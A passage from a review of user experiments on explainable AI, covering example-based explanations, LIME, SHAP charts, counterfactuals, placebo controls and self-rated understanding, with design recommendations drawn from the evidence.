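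Everyone saw the photograph, the network's label and its confidence score. Some groups also saw a heatmap, made with Grad-CAM or with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the set of pixels that best preserves the network's confidence. Another group saw a map that highlighted the most prominent object without using the network being explained. The last group saw the three training images from the predicted class whose activations in the network's final convolutional layer were closest to the photograph's.

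| Shown besides the confidence score | ImageNet (%) | Dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the map of the prominent object. The paper doesn't report a significant advantage over the confidence score alone. On dog breeds, people shown neighbours did significantly worse than those shown only the confidence score.

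Neighbours can help people spot a wrong label. In one example, the network labelled a photograph of a bee-eater as a lorikeet, a kind of parrot, with 20 percent confidence. The neighbours were all lorikeets with a distinctive blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. A participant could reject the label by comparing the birds, without learning anything about how the network had reached it.

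The comparison is much harder with dogs. Nguyen and colleagues mention mountain dogs and Gordon setters, which lay people struggle to tell apart. If the network confuses the two, people may think the neighbours from the wrong breed are a good match and accept the wrong label.

The results also depend heavily on how often the network was wrong. The researchers chose equal numbers of photographs the network had labelled correctly, photographs it had mislabelled and photographs they had subtly altered to fool it. About two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 percent, more than any group achieved on dogs.

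Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs in their natural proportions, where most labels are right. On dogs, people shown neighbours now did best, at 82.9 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for an automatic rule that accepted any label above a confidence threshold. People given explanations tended to accept more labels, which lowers accuracy when many labels are wrong and raises it when few are, so the same neighbours could look harmful in one test and helpful in another.

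Before each question, every participant, including those in the control group, saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it. The experiment therefore tested whether close matches helped people who had already seen ordinary examples, so it may understate how much examples help in general.

A follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers found a larger gap. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7 percent, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0 percent. With so few people, this only weakly supports the main result.

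### Picking mushrooms

In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) had 501 people make decisions about mushrooms with help from an AI classifier. Each person saw one of three explanations: a Grad-CAM heatmap, nearest neighbours, or concepts that NetDissect had assigned to neurons.

Overall, neighbours helped people decide correctly the most, although the effects varied between mushrooms. Explanations seemed especially useful when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a correct one.

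This experiment also measured accuracy at the task. Pictures of similar mushrooms, like a page in a field guide, can probably help someone identify a mushroom even if they know nothing about the classifier. A heatmap doesn't help in this way, because it only highlights parts of the mushroom the person is already looking at. The advantage of neighbours over heatmaps is therefore good evidence that neighbours help people do the task, but weak evidence that they help people understand the model.

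In an earlier mushroom experiment, *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* found that people who received both heatmaps and examples outperformed people who received neither. That design couldn't separate their effects, but the later comparison suggests that the examples may have accounted for most of the improvement.

### Close matches or typical cases

When a network makes a mistake, the closest matches from the predicted class are often the worst examples to show, because they make the error look reasonable. Ford and Keane tried to solve this by choosing more typical members of the class. They tested the idea on handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that their English-speaking participants were unlikely to know.

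Their method gives each training image N in the predicted class a score:

L = Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

P is the median image of the class, each mask Mᵢ keeps only one region that matters for recognising the class, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The three images with the lowest scores become the explanation. The formula doesn't include the digit that the participant has to judge, so the method selects typical members of the class rather than neighbours in the usual sense.

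The 98 participants judged 36 digits, half of which the network had misread. People with typical examples judged 70 percent correctly, and people with ordinary neighbours 65 percent. The benefit came from the digits the network had misread. Participants rated how correct each prediction seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Wrong predictions averaged 2.49 with typical examples and 2.83 with neighbours, while correct ones received almost the same rating in both groups. People with typical examples were also faster, taking 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7, but they didn't find the explanations more helpful or trust the system more.

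The experiment had no group without examples, so it doesn't show how much either kind helped. It also measured whether people could spot errors, not whether they understood them. The ordinary neighbours might even be better for understanding, though Ford and Keane didn't test this. If the training data contains an oddly written 4 that looks just like a misread digit, seeing it could help a developer work out why the network made the mistake, even though it makes the wrong answer look more convincing.

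Typical cases seem to match how people explain errors themselves. Delaney and colleagues asked people to edit digits and simple drawings that a network had misclassified, so that it would classify them correctly. Most counterfactual algorithms look for the smallest possible change, but people made larger, meaningful changes that brought the image closer to a prototype of the other class. However, people don't necessarily learn most from the kind of explanation they produce.

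People also respond well to typical examples when a system fails. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where a neural network tries to guess what people are drawing. When the network failed, users who saw typical drawings of what they had been trying to draw felt they understood the system better and considered it more capable. Comparisons with drawings from other classes did not always improve users' opinions of it.

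Cai and colleagues measured subjective understanding, so their result doesn't show that typical drawings taught people more. They suggest that comparisons sometimes exposed the network's limitations. If so, the comparisons may have been more informative despite being less popular, because someone who sees that the network confuses their drawing with another object learns something about its behaviour, even if they then think less of the network.

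### Can examples help people predict a model?

Few experiments have tested whether examples chosen as explanations improve people's predictions of a model's decisions. In the diabetes experiment in *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa et al., 2021), examples of past situations did not teach people to predict the system's advice, and neither did the rules. This fits the loan case, where a similar applicant with the same outcome doesn't show which feature was decisive.

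Hase and Bansal's Prototype method improved counterfactual simulation, but the gain may have come from the features it listed as much as from the example. Wang and Yin also tested nearest neighbours, but these weren't among the explanations that stood out in their results.

Part-prototype networks are designed to explain their decisions with examples. They compare patches of a new image with patches learned from the training data, and the matching pairs serve as the explanation. In *Human Understanding of AI Decisions* (2024), Davoodi and colleagues had people predict such networks' decisions from these explanations, a direct test of objective understanding. The results differed between types of network, and people found one type, ProtoPool, particularly difficult. Showing real examples therefore doesn't by itself make a network predictable.

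*Overlooked and Underutilized*, a position paper from November 2026, argues that researchers have neglected prototypes for tabular data. It draws on cognitive science research that describes comparison with similar cases as people's preferred way to understand things. Doctors, for example, rely on "illness scripts", mental prototypes of how a disease usually presents. On this view, an explanation that describes a decision boundary gives people the extra work of imagining a typical case.

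The argument plausibly describes how people think, but the model may not work that way. The loan formula adds up weighted features and doesn't compare applicants with typical cases. Someone who earns 60,000, owes 40,000 and has one year in the job resembles the typical refused applicant, (4, 5, 1), more than the typical approved one, (5, 3, 4). A person who judged by resemblance would expect a refusal, but the model calculates a score of 3.0 − 3.2 + 0.3 = 0.1 and approves the loan.

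## Why studies disagree: the test, the data and the reader

LIME helped people predict a model's output on tabular data but not on text. Heatmaps helped with images of huskies and wolves but not with images of foxes. Counterfactuals made a large difference in a game about feeding aliens but a small one for a drink-driving app. Some of this disagreement is probably due to chance, since many of the experiments were small. A few experimenters varied the test, the data or the control within a single study, and their results explain some of it.

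### Predicting an output and changing it

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave the same people two tests of the same model. The study used two models, a linear one that adds up a weight for each word and BERT, a neural network for language. Both classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, which people can do with only about 60 percent accuracy.

The 173 participants practised on 20 reviews, with or without explanations, and then took the test on ten others with no explanations. For each review, they first guessed the model's output (forward simulation). They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident in its output, without changing the experience the review described (a form of counterfactual simulation). The model's confidence updated as they typed.

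Besides using LIME and Integrated Gradients, Arora and colleagues explained BERT indirectly, through a linear model they trained to imitate its outputs on about 13,700 other reviews. They showed participants the linear model's weights, and gave one group a list of the model's 20 strongest words for each class as well.

| Shown during practice | BERT's outputs guessed correctly | BERT's outputs changed by editing in the test |
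|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Weights of the simpler model | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Weights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, but the group with the word list changed an estimated 18.7 percentage points more outputs than the control group (95 percent confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6). Researchers using only forward simulation would have found no significant benefit from the list.

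For example, someone who knows only that the loan model counts debt against applicants can lower anyone's score by adding debt, but can't predict the decision for a borderline applicant. Similarly, participants with the word list needed to remember only a few words that push BERT's prediction one way or the other. In the test, about 18 percent of their insertions contained a word from the list.

The paper's other positive results are less certain. For BERT, the simpler model's weights without the list had an estimated effect of 7.3 points (interval −0.8 to 15.4). People who had seen the linear model's weights lowered its confidence by about three points more than the control group did. This difference is reported as significant, but its interval, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero.

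LIME failed even though people used its highlights. When participants in the LIME group started by replacing a word, they chose one from the most strongly highlighted fifth of the review 67 percent of the time. But editing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words that the other methods highlighted.

Forgetting can't fully explain the poor guesses either. Arora and colleagues put one test review after every two practice reviews to make the lessons easier to remember, but forward simulation still didn't improve.

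### Guessing the AI's decision and making one's own

Buçinca and colleagues asked different questions about the same material. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75 percent of the time. For half of the meals, the explanation showed four similar meals, and for the other half it listed ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised.

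In the first experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. In the second, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and made the decision themselves.

| Experiment | Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the AI's decision | Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Guessing the AI's decision | Trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
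| Making one's own decision | Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Making one's own decision | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Making one's own decision | Trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |

Neither the first experiment nor people's ratings indicated that the ingredient list would make people more likely to accept bad advice. People making their own decisions trusted the ingredient list more, even though they did worse with it when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

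The guessing experiment is weak evidence about understanding. Anyone who always answered with the true fat content would have matched the AI 75 percent of the time, more often than the participants did. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it is unclear whether either kind helped people predict the AI.

The second experiment did have control groups. People were right 46 percent of the time without the AI, 68 percent with its recommendation alone and 74 percent with an explanation as well. The gain from explanations was significant (p = 0.02), but most of the improvement came from the recommendation.

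A smaller follow-up suggests why the two questions led to different preferences. Eleven people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the guessing experiment. Talking through each decision may have made them study the explanations as closely as people do when they have to guess the AI's answer.

### Weights and rules on two datasets

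Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave people the same tests on two datasets. One neural network classified wines as high or low quality using six attributes such as alcohol and acidity, and another classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous using six physical attributes. The experimenters called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

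The explanations described the whole model. One group saw the weights of a linear formula, another saw the rules of a decision tree, and a third saw one or the other at random on each trial. The formula and the tree were simpler models that imitated the network, and the experimenters chose cases so that each of the two matched the network's output 90 percent of the time.

The 340 participants each made 40 predictions with feedback and then edited 40 cases to change the output, more than 27,000 trials in total. The explanation was visible on some trials and hidden on others. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and did not take part, so the results apply to people who could already read the displays.

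These three differences between weights and rules were significant (p < 0.005):

| Data and test | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wine, forward simulation, explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms, forward simulation, explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Wine, counterfactual simulation | 43.6% | 26.8% |

The wine data is close to linear, so a sum of weights describes it well. The mushroom data is less linear, and a tree can handle combinations of features that a sum can't. In the loan model, for example, a tree can use two questions to express the extra penalty for having both high debt and a short time in the job, while no set of weights captures it exactly. However, the mushroom tree also had two fewer endpoints than the wine tree, which may have made it easier to read, and two datasets aren't enough to separate these causes.

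The results also depended on whether people had to remember the explanation. When people could see the rules for the wine data, they predicted 74.8 percent of the outputs correctly, so weights had an advantage in forward simulation only when the explanation was hidden. Hiding the rules lowered accuracy by 10.9 points for wine and 14.8 points for mushrooms, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. Experimenters may therefore prefer rules if they leave explanations on the screen and weights if they remove them before the test.

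The length of the explanation made no significant difference, either between trees with two and three levels or between formulas with three and six weights.

People did worse on counterfactual simulation than on forward simulation, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of reasoning backwards from an output. But the gap looks larger than it is in the raw percentages, because guessing gives 50 percent in forward simulation, whereas a random edit may succeed much less often.

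The instructions also penalised people who followed the explanation exactly. Participants had to change an attribute as little as possible, but the tree's thresholds differed slightly from the network's. Someone who understood the tree perfectly could have moved the alcohol level just past the tree's threshold and still failed to change the network's output.

Every group saw explanations, so the experiment shows which kind worked better, not how much either one added to watching the model.

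### Seven ways to use an explanation

Before the main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues had 24 students think aloud while they worked with weights and rules. They identified seven strategies, which the table applies to the refused loan applicant:

| Task | Explanation | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Weights | Rough arithmetic | "2 minus 3 is negative, so refuse" |
| Forward | Weights | Judging by size and direction | "Her debt is high and her income is low, so refuse" |
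| Forward | Rules | Following the tree | "Debt above 35,000, less than three years in the job, so refuse" |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Reverse arithmetic | "She is 0.6 short and debt has a weight of 0.8, so cut debt by 0.75" |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Adjusting by feel | "Debt matters most, so cut it until she seems likely to pass" |
| Counterfactual | Rules | Crossing a threshold | "Move debt just below 35,000" |
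| Counterfactual | Either | Repeating an earlier change | "Cut debt by 10,000, like last time" |

Each strategy can fail. Rough arithmetic is unreliable when the total is close to zero, where one student found "the exact math involved is too complicated". Following a tree from memory fails if the person recalls the wrong threshold. Repeating an earlier change doesn't account for how the new case differs from the old one.

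### A model of the reader

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then built CoXAM, a computer model of a person who uses these strategies. It stores each weight, and each part of the tree, as a separate item in memory. The activation of an item is

A = ln(Σⱼ Δtⱼ^(−0.5)) − m + ε

Here Δtⱼ is the time since the simulated person's j-th use of the item, m is the number of mismatches between the item and what they are trying to recall, and ε is random noise. The person remembers the item only if A is above a threshold.

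Suppose someone used the weight for debt 1, 4 and 16 seconds ago. Without mismatches or noise, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so A is ln 1.75, or about 0.56. If they had used it only once, 16 seconds ago, A would be ln 0.25, or about −1.39. With a threshold of 0, they would remember the weight only in the first case.

One possible reason rules are harder to use from memory is that a person has to recall three things at each branching point in a tree: the attribute, the threshold and where the branch leads. A path through three branching points therefore requires nine correct recalls. If each succeeds 90 percent of the time, all nine succeed only about 39 percent of the time. Someone who forgets one of six weights can often still make a good guess from the other five.

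CoXAM also has to choose a strategy. It weighs the probability of a correct answer, U, against the expected time, T:

V = U − γ · T

The number γ sets how much more accurate a strategy must be for each extra second it takes. If γ is 0.01, a strategy that takes two seconds longer must be at least two percentage points more accurate to be worth using. On the wine data, judging by size was slightly more accurate than following the tree, but took an estimated 11.1 seconds instead of 9.1. When both kinds of explanation were available, CoXAM mostly followed the tree.

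After the researchers tuned three settings for each participant, CoXAM's average accuracy in forward simulation was typically within 1.8 points of the human average for each condition. For counterfactual simulation, the typical error was 5.5 points. The researchers tuned CoXAM on the same answers they used to test it, so these results show that it can describe existing data but don't show whether it can predict the results of a new experiment.

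The simulated readers suggest that the choice of strategy can matter more than the choice of explanation:

| Strategy for using weights | Wine | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by size and direction | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Rough arithmetic | 48.1% | 62.7% |

The wine attributes have larger values, so the sums are harder to do in your head. Two readers given the same weights for the wine model could therefore differ by 25 points, which is more than the difference between weights and rules in any of the human comparisons. An experiment whose participants like to calculate could easily reach a different conclusion about weights from one whose participants go by general impression.

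CoXAM leaves out what people already know about the subject, which made a large difference in Wang and Yin's experiments.

### What the control group sees

A control can also change the conclusion, as an experiment with fake explanations illustrates. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked them to choose the one that would be more accurate in practice. The test listings were from New York. The better model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings.

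Everyone saw bar charts of feature importance. For one group, the bars were random numbers, a "placebo explanation". The others saw SHAP values or the weights of one of two kinds of linear model, ridge and lasso. The experiment used a basic set of 19 features and a larger set with eight more. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Explanation | Basic features | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
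| Placebo | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge weights | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso weights | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

With the larger set, SHAP looked 19.5 points better than guessing but only 9.3 points better than the placebo. Ridge weights were 13.5 points worse than the placebo.

People may have done better than chance with random bars because the display also showed each model's error on the listing in question. Choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right for five out of ten pairs with the basic features and six out of ten with the larger set, almost exactly how the placebo group scored. Dinu and colleagues had told participants not to rely on this error alone, and they present this account as a guess. If it is right, the placebo group's score shows how much people could achieve with the rest of the display, and anyone comparing results with 50 percent would have credited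 that to the explanation.

The task measured whether people could pick the better model, not whether they could predict what either model would do. The study also had no group without bar charts, so the random bars might themselves have helped or distracted people.

An explanation can add less when the control group sees more of the model's outputs, because those outputs give people information about the model that a placebo does not. In the experiment by Arora and colleagues, every group could test the model by editing reviews. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review and saw the model's output for about 225 different texts, compared with 16 practice examples for Hase and Bansal's students. LIME and Integrated Gradients gave no detectable advantage over this control in the test.

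The word list still helped. Editing one review at a time shows what a word does in that review, but is probably a slow way to find the strongest words overall. An explanation may be most useful when it contains something people would rarely discover by trying out inputs.

Other experiments fit this pattern. Counterfactuals helped a great deal in the alien game, where the control group may have seen no successful diets. They had no significant overall advantage in the Two4Two experiment, where the control group saw 50 sorted images. But these experiments also differed in their tasks, models and participants. A direct test would vary only the number of outputs people see, with and without an explanation.

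A control group that sees many outputs isn't always hard to beat. The control group for BERT saw hundreds of outputs and still guessed only 57.1 percent correctly. The animals in Two4Two differ in a few visible ways, whereas the difference between BERT's "genuine" and "fake" reviews is spread over many words.

### Ratings before and after a test

Studies that rely on ratings can disagree because participants give their ratings at different points in the experiment. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate their understanding of the same model up to five times. They suspected an "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists first demonstrated this with everyday objects and natural phenomena.

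The model predicted the risk that a borrower would default. Participants explored a table of 16 loan requests in which coloured cells showed the SHAP values. They then wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and finally saw the correct answers. Forty people did this with a moderator on a video call, and 107 did it alone online. The online group also rated their understanding before they saw any SHAP values. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

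| Moment of rating | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only predictions | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

These ratings don't quite fit the summary by Rong and colleagues, who report that ratings fell once people had to apply their understanding. The ratings fell when people learned how they had done and, with a moderator present, when they had to write an explanation. Answering the questions didn't lower the ratings in either group, so someone can apparently fail a test of understanding without noticing.

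The lower ratings were more realistic. The moderated group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. If the study had ended after the second rating, SHAP would have appeared to significantly improve people's understanding. The increase in that rating is hard to attribute to SHAP, because everyone in the online group saw the predictions first and had spent more time with the model by the second rating.

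Researchers still ask people to rate their own understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raised perceived understanding for all seven visualisations it tested. The results from Chromik and colleagues suggest that those ratings might change after a test with feedback.

Explanations don't always raise ratings, either. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) compared written explanations, explanations with graphs, and no explanation in a system that makes recommendations to groups. It found no significant differences in objective understanding (p = 0.23) or subjective understanding (p = 0.10).

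### What a count of positive results hides

In a survey of 97 papers, Rong and colleagues listed which studies found a benefit from explanations compared with no explanation, and which did not. For subjective understanding, eight papers have a positive result and three have a mixed or non-positive one. For objective understanding, eight have a positive result and seven have a mixed or non-positive one, with four papers in both groups.

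Several of these entries look different next to the original results:

- For Hase and Bansal, the survey treats LIME on tables as the only success. It leaves out the gain of 9.5 points that prototypes produced in counterfactual simulation, which was also significant.
- For Arora and colleagues, it lists the linear model's weights as a success and says that nothing significantly helped people edit reviews to change BERT's output. The word list for BERT had a much larger and more certain effect than those weights.
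- The heatmap experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues counts as positive, although participants with heatmaps predicted fewer outputs correctly than someone who always answered "yes" would have.
- Chromik and colleagues appear among the positive results for subjective understanding, because ratings rose when people first saw SHAP values. By the end, the online group's ratings were lower than before they had seen any.

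The experiment by Sixt and colleagues isn't in the count, presumably because its control was a grid of example images rather than no explanation.

Even an accurate count would be misleading, because significance depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by five percentage points, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 30 people in each group, an experiment has only about a 16 percent chance of finding a significant difference. With 250, the chance is about 80 percent. Small and large experiments together would produce mixed results even if the explanation worked equally well in all of them.

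A meta-analysis avoids this problem by averaging the sizes of the effects, with more weight on the more precise experiments. In meta-analyses of decisions made with AI help, explanations added little or nothing to the AI's prediction alone, and the type of explanation made little difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning design flaws that could distort the results, tended to report larger gains. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) covers 90 studies but is about trust. Neither decision quality nor trust can be used as a measure of objective understanding.

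There may also be too few comparable experiments to average. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128, or 0.7 percent, included any evaluation with people. Rong and colleagues cite a much higher figure, 20 percent, partly because it is a share of only the papers that evaluate explanations in some way. The search also relied on keywords, so it probably missed some experiments. Even among the 128, many will have measured trust or satisfaction, and the rest differ in tests, data and controls.

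## What the results imply for the design of explanations

Designers of explanations have to decide how much of the model's behaviour to show, which changes to demonstrate, what chart to use and what to say about each explanation's limits. Experiments directly support some of these choices, but others rest on an argument or on one small study that recorded only what people liked.

### Show the model's outputs first

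Showing people the model's outputs on many cases before adding anything else takes the least work and is among the best-supported choices. For the made-up lender, this could be a table of 40 past applicants sorted by score, from clear refusals through borderline cases to clear approvals. In the Two4Two experiment, neither of the two explanations did significantly better overall than a grid of this kind.

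The support is strong for material with a few visible attributes and much weaker for text. People who had seen BERT's output for hundreds of versions of hotel reviews could still barely predict what it would output. If users can't predict a model from its outputs alone, the designer has a good reason to add an explanation.

People also can't tell from a table of outputs whether the model uses an attribute or whether that attribute is only correlated with one it uses. To tell the difference, they need to see what happens when only one attribute changes.

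### Change one attribute at a time

If two attributes change together, nobody can tell which one altered the output. Even faint, unintended changes can mislead people, as changes in the background did in the Two4Two counterfactuals.

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, watched what people do when they make the changes themselves. Their 24 participants saw heatmaps, concepts and prototypes for a bird classifier. In one version, they could edit the bird with six menus, for instance to turn a red wing blue, and see how the prediction and the explanation changed. With two options each, the menus allowed 2⁶ = 64 birds, but in 61 of the 72 trials participants restored each part before changing the next, which left only the original and six edited birds to compare. Eleven participants still had trouble separating the effects of the edits, and the paper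 suggests allowing only one edit at a time.

This evidence shows how people like to work but not what they learn, because the explanations were mock-ups and the paper reports no accuracy scores. In interviews, 20 people found the editing useful for understanding the model's reasoning, but 12 found it overwhelming. Participants ranked a simpler feature higher, one that named each part of the bird when they moved the cursor over it.

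Explanations that change one attribute at a time also don't show how attributes interact. In the loan model with the extra penalty for combining high debt with a short time in the job, the refused applicant scores −1.6. Cutting her debt to the average raises her score by 1.8, and extending her time in the job to the average raises it by 1.6. Someone who added the two effects would expect a score of 1.8 after both changes, but the actual score is 0.8, because both effects include removing the same penalty. A designer could show a few combined changes after the single ones.

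The case for single changes is sensible but indirect, because none of these experiments compared single changes with combined ones and then measured what people knew about the model.

### Give a range and more than one option

A range is easy to state when only one attribute changes. Under the original formula, the lender could tell the refused applicant, "With your current income and time in the job, we approve any debt up to 32,500."

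There is strong evidence that ranges help people understand the case being explained, but little evidence that they teach people how a model treats other cases. In the loan experiment, people shown ranges did far better than people shown single points on questions about the application they had just seen explained. In the house price experiment, ranges did not detectably improve people's predictions of the AI's output for new houses.

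Several counterfactuals also seem better than one. Bove (2023) reports in her doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, that people found a loan decision more intelligible when they saw several. Intelligibility here covers both objective understanding and satisfaction. Her questionnaire asked what kind of information the examples gave and what effects the changes would have, so it mainly tested how well people read the explanations. The support for a wider benefit is therefore moderate at best.

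### Letting people explore

Designers often add buttons and sliders in the hope that people will learn more by exploring. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, tested this with 80 people and a car insurance price. Everyone saw a set of cards with the SHAP value of each feature for a fictional customer. The experimenters then varied two additions:

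- Context consisted of a short text on how the model works, an expert's note on why each feature matters, and a card stating that the model ignores gender.
- Exploration consisted of buttons for sorting the cards and pages that showed the price for other values of a feature.

Participants could use the interface while they judged 22 statements, such as whether a certain feature affected the customer's price.

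| Added to the cards | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| Context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| Exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| Both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Both additions significantly raised satisfaction, but neither significantly raised the number of correct answers. Adding context produced an average gain of 1.15 correct answers (p = 0.06), and the data are compatible with anything from no gain to slightly more than two extra answers. Part of that gain may have come from people reading the answers off the added text, which told them which information the model uses.

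The result for exploration is surprising, since the extra pages showed people many more of the model's outputs. A 2019 experiment by Cheng and colleagues found that an interactive explanation of university admissions did improve objective understanding, although people spent longer on it. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* that the interactive version in such comparisons usually gives people more information about the model, so a gain doesn't show that the control itself helped.

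They designed an experiment to separate the two. For 30 minutes, 64 students of technical subjects studied a model with five features, labelled A to E, of which only A, B and C affected the output. All the students could generate as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked for the same ten cases. The groups differed in who adjusted the sliders that determined which features were likely to change.

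| Who set the sliders | Objective understanding (out of 10) | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, settings fixed | 7.73 | 4.27 | 9.27 |
| The computer, at random | 7.67 | 3.52 | 7.90 |
| The participant | 7.43 | 3.05 | 12.76 |

Objective understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the effect of controlling the sliders, compared with fixed settings, between −1.2 and +0.6 points, so a large benefit is unlikely, at least for a model this simple. People who controlled the sliders were significantly more frustrated than either other group, and they rated their own understanding significantly lower than the group with fixed settings did. All three groups had counterfactuals, so the experiment doesn't show whether counterfactuals improved understanding.

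On this evidence, sliders are worth adding if they reveal something about the model that people would otherwise miss. There is no good evidence that control helps people understand a model when they could get the same information without it.

### Choosing a chart

*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three common charts for SHAP values. A bar chart draws each feature's contribution from a common zero line. A waterfall chart starts each bar where the last one ended, so the bars lead from the average prediction to the prediction being explained. A force plot puts the positive contributions on one side of the prediction and the negative ones on the other.

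In two experiments with 546 people in total, each participant used two of the charts to answer questions about predicted house prices. The table shows the chance that a typical participant in the first experiment answered correctly, calculated from the coefficients in the paper's statistical model:

| Type of question | Bar | Waterfall | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most | 87% | 88% | 77% |
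| Whether a feature raises or lowers the price | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| What several features add up to | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Overall, the waterfall chart had no clear advantage over the bar chart, even on questions about adding contributions, which it is meant to make easier. The force plot was significantly worse on the basic questions, but this disadvantage was less clear in the second experiment, which used redesigned versions of the waterfall chart and force plot. Which chart worked best depended little on participants' visual skills or knowledge of AI.

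Participants also rated the force plot as less informative, and people who found a chart more informative tended to answer more questions correctly. This is one of the few experiments in which higher ratings went with higher scores.

The advice to prefer a plain bar chart therefore has fairly strong support, but only for helping people read SHAP values. Someone could answer every question about the chart and still be unable to predict the price of another house. Collaris and colleagues acknowledge that they used understanding of the explanation as a proxy for understanding of the model.

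### Match the form to the question

A refused applicant who wants to know how to get the loan needs a counterfactual. An auditor who wants to know which features the lender relies on needs importance scores for many applicants, or a demonstration of what happens when each feature changes alone. The argument for matching the explanation to the question is strong because it doesn't depend on how people think. In one of Fernández-Loría's examples, the feature with the largest importance score can never affect the decision, so even someone who understood the scores perfectly would give bad advice about that feature.

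The experimental support is more modest. Heatmaps were most useful in the husky and wolf task, where people mainly had to identify which part of the image mattered. The word list for BERT helped people change the model's output but did not help them predict it. Hase and Bansal came closest to a direct test by using the same five methods for two kinds of question, but their estimates were too uncertain to show which method suits which question.

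### Correct explanations that people misread

People readily use an explanation to answer questions it doesn't address. In Xuan, Small and colleagues' *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, 200 people saw four explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a disease. All the explanations were correct, because they came from models simple enough to check. For each one, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation contained enough information to tell whether one of the statements was true, but not the other.

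In one counterfactual explanation, the model would have predicted a low risk for a person if their glucose had been 150 and their body mass index 30. Only 39 percent of participants recognised that such an explanation doesn't show how important the two features are. The other 61 percent thought they could tell from it whether a statement about the features' importance was true or false.

They couldn't, because something as arbitrary as the units of measurement can affect which feature a counterfactual changes, as it did for the loan model.

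People were even worse at recognising the limits of the other three explanations, which included global feature importance and a chart of how the prediction changes with two features. The chart was the easiest to read. With it, 85 percent of people correctly judged the statement it settled, compared with 68 percent for feature importance and 53 percent for counterfactuals. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations people find easy to understand are also more likely to mislead them.

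The scoring may exaggerate this pattern. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to every open statement and to no others. A participant who did not understand the explanation and chose "cannot infer" both times would have received credit for recognising its limits, so difficult explanations could look less misleading than they are. This might also explain why people who answered the open statements correctly were less confident than those who got them wrong.

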